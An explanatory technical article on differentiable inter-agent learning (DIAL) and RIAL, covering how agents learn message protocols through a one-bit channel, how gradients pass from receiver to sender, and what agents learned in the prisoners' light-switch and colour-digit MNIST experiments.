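# Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) and how to check whether a learned message protocol means anything

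## Why is it hard for agents to invent their own messages?

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) is a method for training a team of artificial agents to invent their own messages. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced it together with a simpler method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL). The agents are neural networks that learn by trial and error. They get a channel, often only one bit wide, and a task they cannot do well without it, but the messages have no preset meanings. The agents work out a protocol, which is a set of rules for which message to send in each situation and how to act on a message when it arrives. An agent is a sender when it emits a message and a receiver when it gets one, and the same agent can be both.

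DIAL belongs to the field of emergent communication. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes the usual experiment, in which agents with no prior training pass each other initially meaningless symbols and gradually agree on useful meanings. In practice, many teams of agents never start using the communication channel, and the cause is the problem itself more than any particular algorithm.

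### One team, partial views

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) describes a task in which a drone can see which of four sectors holds a goal. A ground vehicle has to drive to the goal but cannot see it. Two bits from the drone would be enough to tell the vehicle which sector to drive to.

This kind of problem is formally called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes it as having several agents, a world state that none of them sees in full, a private observation for each agent, and one reward that they all share. Foerster and colleagues add messages. At every time step, an agent picks an environment action, which changes the world, and a communication action, which other agents observe and which has no direct effect on the world or the reward. A message can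 therefore affect the reward only by changing what a receiver does. Agents have a reason to communicate only because there are several of them and they don't all see the whole state.

Such problems are hard even without a communication channel. An agent with a partial view does best to act on its whole history of observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. By Amato's count, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and five steps has 2^(2^5) deterministic policies, about 4.3 billion. If the agent can also send and receive one bit at each step, it chooses among four combinations of action and message, and reacts to four combinations of observation and incoming bit. The same formula then gives 4^(4^5) policies, a number with 617 digits. Real methods do not search by listing policies, but the figure shows how much a one-bit channel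 increases the number of possible policies.

### What an agent learns from

RIAL and DIAL both build on Q-learning. A Q-value, Q(s, u), is the total reward an agent can expect from taking action u in state s and continuing from there, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. An agent with accurate Q-values takes the action with the highest one. To learn accurate values, it must also try other actions sometimes, so agents commonly use an ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value. Foerster and colleagues set ε to 0.05.

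In deep Q-learning a neural network with weights θ computes the Q-values. Training minimises the average squared gap between the network's estimate and a target y:

L(θ) = E[(y − Q(s, u; θ))²], where y = r + γ max Q(s′, u′; θ⁻)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the next actions u′. The symbol θ⁻ stands for an older, frozen copy of the weights, which keeps the target from changing at every update. Suppose the network estimates the value of an action at 0.4. The agent takes it, gets no reward, and lands in a state whose best action is worth 1. With γ = 1 the target is 1, the error is 0.6 and the loss is 0.36, so training raises the estimate. Most versions also use experience replay, which stores past steps and trains the network on random batches of them. Consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data by themselves (Hernandez-Leal,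 Kartal and Taylor, 2018, *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

Training reduces the loss by following its gradient, which is how steeply the loss changes as each weight changes on its own. Backpropagation computes the gradient in one backward pass, starting from the loss and multiplying slopes layer by layer. This requires every step to be smooth. Sending a discrete message is not smooth, because the sender picks the best of several options, and a tiny change in a weight either leaves that pick unchanged or flips it to another option. So in an ordinary set-up, no gradient gets from the receiver back to the sender.

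The formulas above apply when the agent sees the full state. When it sees only part of the state, one observation may fit many states, so the agent needs memory. A recurrent network provides this memory by carrying a vector of numbers, h, from each step to the next as a running summary of what has happened. The Q-value then becomes Q(o, h, u), where the current observation o and the summary h replace the state.

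In centralised learning with decentralised execution, the algorithm may use any information during training, for instance in a robot simulator. This includes the other agents' weights and anything sent through unlimited communication between them. Once deployed, each agent has only its own observations and the messages that the task permits. DIAL depends on this arrangement because it sends the receiver's error gradient back through the channel during training. The approach does not suit every problem, since some agents have to learn after deployment. Amato traces the idea to 1950s work on team decisions and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined it.

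### Two good codes and no reason to start on either

The smallest version of the difficulty needs two agents and one bit. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, analyse a sender that is in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and sends X or Y. The receiver guesses the state. A right guess pays +1 and a wrong one −1. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probability that the sender emits X in state 1 and in state 2, and q_X and q_Y for the probability that the receiver guesses "1" after X and after Y. Leaving aside any cost of communicating, the average reward comes out as

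(p₁ − p₂)(q_X − q_Y)

The first bracket measures how far the message depends on the state, and the second how far the guess depends on the message.

| Sender | Receiver | p₁ − p₂ | q_X − q_Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X in state 1, Y in state 2 | guesses 1 on X, 2 on Y | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y in state 1, X in state 2 | guesses 2 on X, 1 on Y | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| X in state 1, Y in state 2 | guesses 2 on X, 1 on Y | 1 | −1 | −1 |
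| X in state 1, Y in state 2 | ignores the message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sends at random | guesses 1 on X, 2 on Y | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two opposite codes earn the full reward, and the task favours neither. If the sender uses one code and the receiver uses the other, they do worse than if they hadn't communicated. Neither agent benefits from doing its own part perfectly if the other ignores the messages or sends meaningless ones.

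Untrained agents begin with both brackets near zero. The slope of the reward with respect to p₁ is q_X − q_Y, and with respect to q_X it is p₁ − p₂, so at the start neither agent gains much by changing alone. Random initial weights push the brackets slightly off zero, for example to 0.10 and 0.04. In state 1, the average reward is then 0.08 higher for X than for Y, but the reward in each round is +1 or −1. The sender needs roughly 625 rounds in that state before the sampling error of the comparison shrinks to 0.08, and the receiver is changing during those rounds. If learning does take hold, these initial values decide which code the agents learn. With exact gradients and equal learning rates, brackets of the same sign reinforce each other, and if the signs differ, the bracket with the smaller magnitude changes sign to match the other.

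Any penalty on communication makes inventing messages harder. Lőrincz and colleagues penalize the sender for speaking and the receiver for listening. Both then have a reason to communicate less while the messages are still worthless, and they may stop before the messages acquire a meaning. In simulations of 1,000 runs, agents that did not model each other succeeded less often as the penalty increased.

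Training both agents jointly does not remove every obstacle either. In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (Cope and McBurney, 2024), a speaker either signals or takes another action that gives the team a fixed reward u, and a listener guesses which of several equally likely states holds. A correct guess adds a reward of 1. With four states and u = 0.3, the best strategy without signalling averages 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, while a perfect code earns 1. A half-formed code that leads to a correct guess half the time earns only 0.5, so an optimiser that keeps the better of the two strategies discards it. To be kept, a code must lead to correct guesses more than 55% of the time.

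A sender whose messages carry no information and a receiver that ignores them are in equilibrium, as Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They call the difficulty of leaving this equilibrium a joint exploration problem. It can arise even in tasks that favor communication. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) classes DIAL's tasks as cheap talk with a common payoff, meaning that messages don't directly affect the payoff and all players want the same outcome. On that analysis, we should expect an informative protocol whose message meanings are arbitrary.

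An experiment by Eccles and colleagues shows how hard it can be for agents to leave that state. One agent sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The other sees a second digit and must name the sum. In 50 runs with reward as the only training signal, the agents never found a useful code. When the researchers added a training term that pushed the speaker to send different symbols in different situations, 98% of runs succeeded. A term that pushed only the listener, to act differently on different symbols, brought success in 88%. Helping either agent was usually enough, as one would expect if each agent's main obstacle is the other's lack of progress. The result depends on the task, though. In a treasure hunt through tunnels, 28% of runs succeeded without either term.

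Chauhan and Bera found the same bottleneck in 2026, in a simulation where two robot arms move a shared object and only one of them can see the target. Over 25 runs per condition, a hand-written two-bit message gave a success rate of 0.936. A learned message of the same size gave 0.562, statistically no better than the 0.494 achieved with no message. Two bits were therefore enough, but the agents didn't learn to use them well. When the sender learned with a receiver that already acted on messages, success rose to 0.857. However, that setup also inherited trained movement skills and had twice the total training, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the receiver.

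### The direct approach: RIAL

RIAL treats a message as one more action and learns its value from reward. Each agent has a recurrent Q-network that outputs one Q-value for every environment action and one for every message. The agent chooses an action and a message separately, each by the ε-greedy rule. This keeps the network smaller, since ten actions and sixteen messages need only 26 outputs, while a value for every combination would need 160. The network also takes the agent's own previous action and message as input.

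Foerster and colleagues found it essential to turn off experience replay. Because both agents are learning, a stored episode shows how an earlier version of the receiver reacted to a message, and the current version may react differently. The researchers also tried parameter sharing, in which all agents use one set of weights. Each agent still runs its own copy of the network, with its own observations and memory, and gets its index number as an input so that it can specialise. Sharing speeds up learning because there are fewer weights to learn. Without parameter sharing, RIAL makes no use of centralised training.

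RIAL's weakness is the feedback it gives the sender. In a small game like the one-bit example, Foerster and colleagues show that until a protocol exists, every message has an average reward of 0 and a Q-value of 0, so the expected error that should drive learning is 0 − 0. Individual rounds still produce errors, but these are noise. When a round goes badly, the sender lowers the Q-value of the message it sent, even if the message was sensible and the receiver misread it. RIAL still solved some of the original tasks, though it failed on others. In Chauhan and Bera's two-arm task it reached 0.691, which was better than sending no message but well short of the hand-written message.

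This handicap may be worth accepting. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, argue that passing gradients through a continuous channel turns the agents into a single large network. RIAL's agents treat each other as part of the environment, as people do, and Lazaridou and Baroni argue that the discrete bottleneck makes such a simulation truly multi-agent. That is a reason to prefer RIAL for studying how language could arise among separate individuals. The objection matters much less to an engineer who wants to train a team of robots in a simulator.

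### Reading a code from outside

Even when agents succeed in inventing a code, it is specific to the pair that trained together. Chauhan and Bera trained 25 drone-and-vehicle teams separately, then swapped partners between teams. The success rate was 0.980 for partners from the same run and 0.144 for partners from different runs. Relabelling the symbols recovered less than a quarter of the loss, so the codes differed in more than their choice of symbols.

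One standard tool for describing such a code is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a message m and an observation x it is

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m | x)

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable, and H(m | x) is what remains of it once x is known. Let x be a fair coin toss. If the sender copies it, the message is uncertain by 1 bit beforehand and by 0 bits once x is known, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the sender ignores x and tosses a coin of its own, knowing x does not help and the mutual information is 0 bits. A sender that copies correctly nine times in ten scores about 0.53 bits. (Some authors use natural logarithms and report nats. One bit is about 0.69 nats.)

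A sender that always inverts the coin also scores exactly 1 bit. The measure gives the amount of information a message carries, but not what each message stands for or whether any receiver uses it. Good teamwork doesn't show that agents agree on what the messages mean, either. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis and Yaman (2025) trained populations of agents that always reached the best possible coordination, but in some cases the agents involved still interpreted the signals differently.

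That leaves two questions about any invented protocol. How can agents learn one when neither side has a reason to go first? How can an outsider tell what it does from only the messages and the agents' behaviour?

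## How does DIAL let the receiver teach the sender?

During training, DIAL passes each message as a real number straight from the sender's output to the receiver's input, so backpropagation can carry the receiver's error back to the sender. When the receiver misjudges an action, the algorithm calculates how a slightly higher or lower message would have changed the error and adjusts the sender's weights to reduce it. A RIAL sender, by contrast, learns only from how well the team did. Foerster and colleagues compare DIAL's feedback to a face-to-face conversation, where listeners keep showing the speaker whether they have understood. After training, the agents send only bits instead of real numbers.

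### One network with two kinds of output

Each agent runs a recurrent network that Foerster and colleagues call a C-Net. At time step t it computes

(Qₜ, mₜ) = C-Net(oₜ, m̂′ₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, uₜ₋₁, a; θ)

The inputs are the agent's current observation o, the messages m̂′ that the other agents sent one step earlier, the agent's memory h, its previous action u, and its index a. In this section, a prime marks something that belongs to another agent, and a hat marks a message that has passed through the channel.

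In the original design, the network turns the observation, the messages, the action and the index into four vectors of 128 numbers each. It adds these together and passes the sum through two recurrent layers, which hold the memory, and then through two ordinary layers, which produce the outputs. Foerster and colleagues found that training was more stable when they used batch normalisation to rescale the incoming messages to a steady range.

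The first output, Q, has one value for each environment action. The agent picks an action from these by the ε-greedy rule, as in RIAL. The second output, m, is the message, a list of real numbers with one entry for each bit that the channel can carry. The agent computes the message directly from its inputs, much as a hidden layer computes its activations. The message bypasses the action selector, and the agent has no Q-values for comparing messages.

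The two outputs can come from separate networks. In *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023) gave each agent one network for actions and a smaller one for messages. That suited their tasks, where agents only had to pass on part of what they saw. They warn that the split may fail when agents need to communicate about a strategy.

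### The channel in training and in use

Between the sender and the receiver, the message passes through the discretise/regularise unit, or DRU. It has two modes:

- In training, DRU(m) = Logistic(N(m, σ)).
- In execution, DRU(m) = 1 if m > 0, and 0 otherwise.

N(m, σ) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Foerster and colleagues usually set σ to 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The noise makes values in the middle of that range unreliable, so training tends to push messages towards 0 or 1.

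Suppose the sender outputs m = 0.2 during training and the noise is −1. The logistic function is applied to their sum, −0.8, so the receiver gets 0.31. During execution, the same output is above the threshold, so the receiver gets 1. If the sender outputs 3 and the noise is 0.5, the receiver gets 0.97 in training and 1 in execution.

The training mode exists because the threshold would block the gradient. As Vanneste and colleagues explain, the slope of a step function is zero everywhere except at the step itself, where it is infinite. Multiplying by zero would erase the gradient coming back from the receiver. The logistic function has a usable slope of m̂(1 − m̂), which is 0.21 for the message of 0.31 and 0.03 for the message of 0.97. The sender therefore gets a weaker correction when its message is already close to 0 or 1. The noise does not block the gradient, because the trainer adds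 it independently of m, so if m rises by 0.01, the noisy value also rises by 0.01.

### From the receiver's error to the sender's weights

Foerster and colleagues run 32 whole episodes at a time before computing any gradients. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step. For each agent and step, it computes the target y described earlier, which is just the reward if the episode has ended. The agent's error is ΔQ = y − Q, where Q is its estimate for the action it took. The gradient of (ΔQ)² improves the agent's own action values, as in ordinary deep Q-learning.

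DIAL adds a second gradient for the messages. A message sent at step t reaches the other agents at step t + 1, so that is the first step at which it can affect their errors. Let μₜ be the slope of the other agents' later squared errors with respect to the message m̂ₜ. If μₜ is negative, a slightly higher message would have reduced those errors. The algorithm computes it from

μₜ = Σ [ ∂(ΔQ′ₜ₊₁)²/∂m̂ₜ + μ′ₜ₊₁ · ∂m̂′ₜ₊₁/∂m̂ₜ ]

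where the sum runs over the other agents. The first term is the message's effect on a receiver's error at the very next step. The second is its effect through later messages. A receiver may send something different because of what it heard, and μ′ₜ₊₁ measures how much the errors after that depend on what it sends. The algorithm already knows μ′ₜ₊₁, since it started from the end of the episode. At the last step μ is zero, because nobody receives a message sent then.

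The third route is through the receiver's memory, since a receiver can store a message and use it several steps later without passing it on. The recursion has no separate term for this, but Foerster and colleagues describe μ as the derivative of the downstream error, and backpropagation through the recurrent layers includes this effect. This route matters in any task where the receiver must combine several one-bit messages to get an answer.

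To get from the message to the sender's weights, the algorithm multiplies three slopes:

μₜ · ∂m̂ₜ/∂mₜ · ∂mₜ/∂θ

The middle factor is the slope of the DRU. The algorithm adds this product to the gradient from the action values, giving a total ∇θ, and then updates the weights:

θ ← θ − α∇θ

where α is the learning rate. The pseudocode that Foerster and colleagues printed has a plus sign here. Taken literally, it would make the squared errors larger, so the update has to be a subtraction.

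Suppose a receiver estimated the value of its action at 0.4 when the target was 1, an error of 0.6. If its estimate would have risen by 0.5 for each unit increase in the message, the first term of the recursion is −2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.6. If the receiver's own next message would also have risen by 0.5 per unit, and μ′ for that message is 0.2, the second term is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so μ = −0.5. The message was 0.31, where the DRU has a slope of 0.214, so the slope with respect to the sender's raw output is −0.5 × 0.214 = −0.107. If that output rises by 2 for each unit of some weight, the weight's gradient is −0.214, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by about 0.021. In the same situation next time, the sender will output a slightly higher number and the receiver's estimate will be slightly closer to the target.

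The gradient reduces the receiver's prediction error rather than directly raising the reward. If the receiver expected 0 from an action and got −1, DIAL changes the message so that the receiver would have expected less. This helps the team because the receiver compares its estimates before it acts, and more accurate estimates usually lead to better choices. The signal comes from the receiver's loss, so other kinds of loss work too. Freed, Sartoretti and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication Learning via Backpropagation in Discrete Channels with Unknown Noise* that agents could learn to communicate by imitating an expert that demonstrates actions but never sends a message.

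### A game where the average reward gives no guidance

In an appendix, Foerster and colleagues use a tiny game to show why this feedback helps. Agent 1 sees a random digit s1 and agent 2 sees a random digit s2, each 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends a message, and agent 2 then chooses an action a2, which can also be written as 0 or 1. The reward is

r = (−1)^(s1 + s2 + a2)

The team gets +1 if the sum of the three numbers is even and −1 if it is odd. Agent 2 needs to know s1 to choose correctly.

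Before any protocol exists, the receiver's choice does not depend on the message. When a RIAL sender sees s1 = 0, the four combinations of s2 and a2 are therefore equally likely. Two give a reward of +1 and two give −1, so the average reward is 0 whichever message the sender picks. The same holds when s1 = 1. If the Q-values start at 0, every message has the expected error of zero described earlier.

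Now take a DIAL receiver that is slightly sensitive to the message:

Q = εm(−1)^(s2 + a2), with ε = 0.1

Here ε stands for the receiver's sensitivity, not the exploration rate. For simplicity, the example omits the DRU and treats m as any real number. The sender starts with m = 0 for both values of s1, and the receiver then gives both actions a value of 0. The gradient of the receiver's squared error with respect to the message is −2(r − Q) · ∂Q/∂m, which takes the following values.

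| s2 | a2 | ∂Q/∂m | r if s1 = 0 | Gradient if s1 = 0 | r if s1 = 1 | Gradient if s1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 | −1 | 0.2 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it pushes m up when s1 = 0 and down when s1 = 1. The sender starts sending different messages for the two digits, which is what the receiver needs. The reward changes sign from row to row, but so does the receiver's sensitivity. The two changes cancel, so every round pushes the sender in the right direction, even when the team loses.

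The receiver improves along with the sender. If the learning rate is 0.5 and only ε and the two values of m are learned, the first update moves m to 0.1 for one digit and −0.1 for the other. The receiver's sensitivity, ε, stays at 0.1 because the receiver can't learn from a message of 0. ε and the size of m are both about 0.20 after the second update, 0.39 after the third and 0.72 after the fourth. The receiver's estimates are then about 0.52 and −0.52, more than halfway to the true rewards of 1 and −1.

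With ε = 0, every gradient in the table is zero, so the sender gets no learning signal. If m is also 0 for both digits, the receiver has no gradient either, and neither agent learns. DIAL therefore still has the silent equilibrium described earlier, in which the messages carry no useful information and the receiver ignores them. Random initial weights make it unlikely that the agents start exactly there. The initial weights also determine which of the two codes the agents learn. If ε starts at −0.1, the sender's message for each digit moves in the opposite direction.

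The example also assumes that the receiver is sensitive to the message in a very convenient way. Suppose instead that Q = εm, so that a higher message raises the estimate for both actions whatever s2 is. The gradient is then −2rε, which averages to 0 because r does. The sender gets a consistent signal only if the receiver's sensitivity to the message varies with s2 and a2 in the way the reward does. An untrained network has a little of this pattern by chance, and training has to strengthen it. In this game, DIAL therefore makes the chicken-and-egg problem between senders and listeners much smaller but doesn't remove it, although *Learning Translations* (2024) describes backpropagation through the channel as a solution.

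A RIAL receiver could also happen to have the same useful sensitivity to messages. If it always took the higher-valued action, it would act differently on −1 and +1, and a sender choosing between those messages would get clearly different rewards. The zero for RIAL therefore holds only while messages have no useful effect on the receiver's choices. DIAL's advantage is that the sender can learn from a change in the receiver's estimates that is too small to change any action.

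### Why the gradient carries more than a reward

In RIAL, each round gives the sender an error only for the message it sent, so it has to try other messages to learn how well they work. In DIAL, the gradient has one entry for each number in the message, so a single round shows whether each number should go up or down.

According to Freed and colleagues, methods like RIAL treat the channel and everything beyond it as a black box, so the sender has to discover by trial and error how its messages affect other agents. Methods like DIAL compute that influence directly, which they say typically leads to better behaviour after fewer updates. But the gradient only measures the effect of a small change in a message. Flipping a bit outright may have a different effect, particularly when the receiver responds to the message in a complicated way.

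An independent learner cannot learn to send messages without feedback on them. *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Pina et al., 2024) considers agents that each have one network for actions and another for messages, share no weights and learn only from their own losses. An agent's outgoing message affects the other agents' losses but not its own, so its message network receives no gradient and keeps its initial random weights. RIAL avoids this problem by learning a Q-value for each message from the team's reward, and DIAL does so by passing the gradient back from the receiver to the sender.

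Pina and colleagues take another approach and also feed each agent's outgoing message into that agent's own action network. This gives the message network a gradient, and they report that agents can learn to communicate this way. However, the gradient comes from the sender's own value estimates, so training favours messages that help the sender predict its own rewards, whether or not a receiver can use them.

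### Bits instead of a list of messages

The two methods also represent messages differently. RIAL needs a separate output for the Q-value of each possible message. The message it selects is in effect a one-hot code, a list with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. With four possible messages, the third is 0010.

DIAL learns a binary code in which each output is one bit, so n outputs can represent 2ⁿ messages. Two outputs are enough for four messages (00, 01, 10 and 11). The number of outputs saved, compared with using one per message, grows quickly with the number of messages.

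| Possible messages | RIAL outputs for messages | DIAL outputs for messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

An agent with ten actions and sixteen messages thus needs 14 outputs under DIAL and 26 under RIAL. Foerster and colleagues conclude that DIAL can scale to large sets of messages. A binary code also lets agents reuse what they learn. If the first bit comes to mean left or right, it can keep that meaning in half a million messages, while a RIAL agent has to learn the value of each message separately. But DIAL doesn't force each bit to have its own meaning, and a code in which only whole strings have meaning can earn the same reward.

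### What DIAL needs from its trainer

DIAL needs a single training process that can differentiate through every agent's network, because the receiver's gradient has to reach the sender. Computing that gradient takes the receiver's weights, inputs and error. Freed and colleagues envision a central server that collects every agent's data and computes each agent's update. The agents don't need to have the same weights, and Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which each agent had its own.

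This is easy to arrange for a team of robots that one company trains in a simulator, but much harder for cars from rival manufacturers that keep their software private. DIAL also can't train an agent to communicate with a person, or with a partner that it will meet only after deployment. A deployed team can't use DIAL to revise its message code over a one-bit link, because the link doesn't carry gradients back to the sender.

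One way around this is for each agent to model the others. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that centralised training is not always feasible when agents have partly conflicting interests, and offers a decentralised version of its method in which each agent estimates the others' policies and value functions and differentiates through the estimates. An agent can then learn without seeing the others' weights, but a poor estimate will give it a misleading gradient.

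DIAL also assumes that the agents share a reward. Its gradient changes the sender so that the receiver predicts better, which does not hurt a sender with the same goal. But if a car seller knew about a fault and the buyer did not, DIAL would train the seller to reveal it, even if the seller's reward depended on a high price. The gradient through the channel comes from the buyer's error, and the seller's own loss would affect the message only indirectly.

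Gradients can pass between agents with different goals, but the messages may then become harmful. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) kept a common differentiable channel but gave agents their own rewards. It first trained a cooperative team, then froze the team's behaviour while a self-interested agent learned to send the others adversarial messages. So a differentiable channel makes it easier to learn how to influence a receiver, but whether that helps the receiver depends on the rewards.

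The last requirement is a channel with a known derivative, because backpropagation uses the rate at which the receiver's input changes with the sender's output. In training, this derivative is known because Foerster and colleagues designed the DRU, including its noise. A real radio link may corrupt messages in ways that nobody has modelled, and Freed and colleagues point out that its derivatives are then unknown too. RIAL avoids this problem because it doesn't backpropagate through the channel.

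Engineers can deal with this in several ways. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes training with a simulated channel, which can be as simple as added random noise or as detailed as a model that traces radio waves through a particular place. If no differentiable model is available, engineers can use a smooth approximation for the backward pass only. They can also train the agents' perception on an idealised channel first and then learn the communication policy by reinforcement learning, but this loses the gradient from the receiver.

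Freed and colleagues found a way to pass gradients through messages that are discrete even in training. The sender adds random noise to a number between 0 and 1, rounds the result to the nearest of a fixed set of levels and sends that level's index. The receiver looks up the level and subtracts the same noise, which it knows because both agents run the same random number generator. For example, if the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, a sender conveying 0.60 with noise of 0.10 rounds 0.70 to 0.625. The receiver subtracts 0.10 and gets 0.525. Over many draws, the rounding error behaves like random noise that does not depend on the sender's number. The receiver's value is then the original plus noise, so its slope with respect to the original is exactly 1.

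For links with unknown errors, Freed and colleagues also shuffle the message labels at random before sending and unshuffle them on arrival, so that the errors can't depend on which message the sender meant. In two multi-robot tasks, their agents learned about as fast and as well as agents that exchanged real numbers. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, extended the rounding method to numbers of any size and added a penalty for long messages. The extended method cut the data sent by more than a factor of ten without hurting performance when it was built into four existing communication methods.

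The channel must also be open when the agents need it. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of satellites that can communicate by laser only when they are in line of sight. The satellites must learn to get into position before they can learn what to send, and gradients can't teach them this through a closed channel. Lo and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for reaching places where their actions could affect what another agent observes, and used DIAL only after that. They also had to change how DIAL stores experience. Original DIAL learns from complete episodes, because a missing step breaks the chain of gradients, but their base method learned from separate steps. They therefore kept a second store of whole episodes and marked the steps at which a message had got through.

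DIAL also does not cover communication through ordinary actions. In the card game Hanabi, players can give a partner hints about the partner's own cards, but each hint uses up a turn and a token. A partner can also infer something from which card a player chooses to play. These signals reach the partner through the rules of the game, and DIAL has no gradient through those rules.

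## What did DIAL agents learn in the original experiments, and how has the method held up?

Foerster and colleagues tested DIAL on a riddle about prisoners who share a light switch and on two games with handwritten digits. They compared it with RIAL and with agents that could not communicate, and trained both methods with and without weight sharing between agents. In their plots, they averaged the reward over several runs and divided it by the best average reward that agents could earn if they saw the whole state, so a score of 1 is perfect.

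### Three prisoners and a light switch

In the riddle, a warden keeps n prisoners in separate cells. Each day he picks one at random, possibly someone he has picked before, and takes him to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees whether the switch is on or off and may change it. He may also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong.

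In the simulated version, the switch is a one-bit message that only the next visitor receives. A correct announcement earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns −1. If nobody makes an announcement within 4n − 6 days, where n is the number of prisoners, the reward is 0. Three prisoners therefore have six days, and four have ten.

All three prisoners get into the room within the six-day limit only 74% of the time, so no team can average more than 0.74. If a team ignores the switch and the visitor on the last day always announces, it averages 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, which is 65% of the maximum.

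The number of possible policies is enormous. On any day a prisoner is outside the room, inside with the switch on, or inside with it off, so after t days he has 3^t possible histories. For each history, the paper's formula allows four combinations of action and message. Over T days this comes to

4^((3^(T+1) − 3)/2)

policies. For T = 10 it is 4^88572, a number with 53,326 digits. Foerster and colleagues first printed this as the total for four prisoners, but by their own formula it belongs to one. The later version of the paper has 4^354288 for all four. Both figures are too high, because a prisoner outside the room has nothing to choose.

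With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned an optimal policy within about 5,000 episodes, with or without shared weights. (The text gives this figure in episodes, but the plot is in epochs. If an epoch is one batch of 32 episodes, the figure is about 160,000 episodes.) DIAL with shared weights reached an optimal policy much faster than RIAL. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared weights did best, and RIAL with separate weights did no better than agents that had no switch.

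To see what the three prisoners had learned, Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 episodes and extracted a decision tree, which is a series of simple questions that leads to an action. The agents had learned to count. From day 2 on, one position of the switch means that one prisoner has visited and the other means that two have:

- On day 2, the visitor knows whether he was also there on day 1. If he was, he sets the switch to "one", and otherwise to "two".
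- From day 3, a visitor who has been there before leaves the switch alone.
- A newcomer who finds "one" changes it to "two".
- A newcomer who finds "two" must be the third prisoner, so he announces.

If the warden picks prisoners 3, 2, 3 and 1, prisoner 2 sets the switch to "two", prisoner 3 leaves it, and prisoner 1 announces on day 4. The switch never has to stand for "three", because the game is over by then.

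*Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes a different strategy, the best-known human solution to the riddle without a time limit. The prisoners appoint a counter, who is the only one allowed to turn the switch off. Everyone else turns it on once. After turning it off n − 1 times, the counter announces that everyone has visited the room. With three prisoners this takes 10.5 days on average, so it would usually not finish within six days. The DIAL agents found a faster rule that relies on everyone knowing what day it is.

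The tree is fairly strong evidence because it covers both how the agents set the switch and how they respond to it. A newcomer on day 3 or later knows nothing about the others except the date and the position of the switch. If newcomers on the same day announce at one position and not at the other, the switch must be causing the difference. However, the tree groups all days from the third onwards, and the paper does not report how often the tree's predictions matched the agents' choices. The tree also describes the version of the riddle that every method solved. With four prisoners, a newcomer may be the second, third or fourth, which one bit cannot fully distinguish, and nobody extracted a tree for the agents' behaviour in that version.

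The earlier paper interpreted a protocol differently, by comparing it with a known solution. In its hats riddle, prisoners stand in line and each must name the colour of his own hat, red or blue. Each sees the hats in front of him and hears the answers from behind. In the known solution, the first prisoner says "blue" if he sees an even number of blue hats, and everyone else can then work out his own colour. Foerster and colleagues trained agents by reward alone, and teams of ten came close to the optimal score. The agents' answers matched the known solution 100% of the time with three or five prisoners and 79.6% with eight. With 12, 16 or 20, the match was between 50% and 53%, about what guessing would give. A low match rules out the known code, but it doesn't show whether the larger teams used a different code or none.

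### Why parity is worth more than colour

In colour-digit MNIST, each of two agents sees an image of a handwritten digit in red or green. MNIST is a standard collection of such digits. Each agent sends one bit, and then each chooses an action, 0 or 1. Let u be an agent's action, c its colour (0 or 1) and d its digit, and let a prime mark the partner's colour and digit. Foerster and colleagues give each agent the reward

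r = 2(−1)^(u + c + d′) + (−1)^(u + d + c′)

and the team gets the sum of both agents' rewards. A term is positive when its exponent is even.

An agent has to know whether its partner's digit is odd or even to make the term worth 2 positive, and its partner's colour to make the term worth 1 positive. One bit can carry only one of these facts, and the term that depends on the other averages 0 if colours and parities are equally likely.

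| What both agents send | Average of the term worth 2 | Average of the term worth 1 | Team's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| colour | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| parity | 2 | 0 | 4 |

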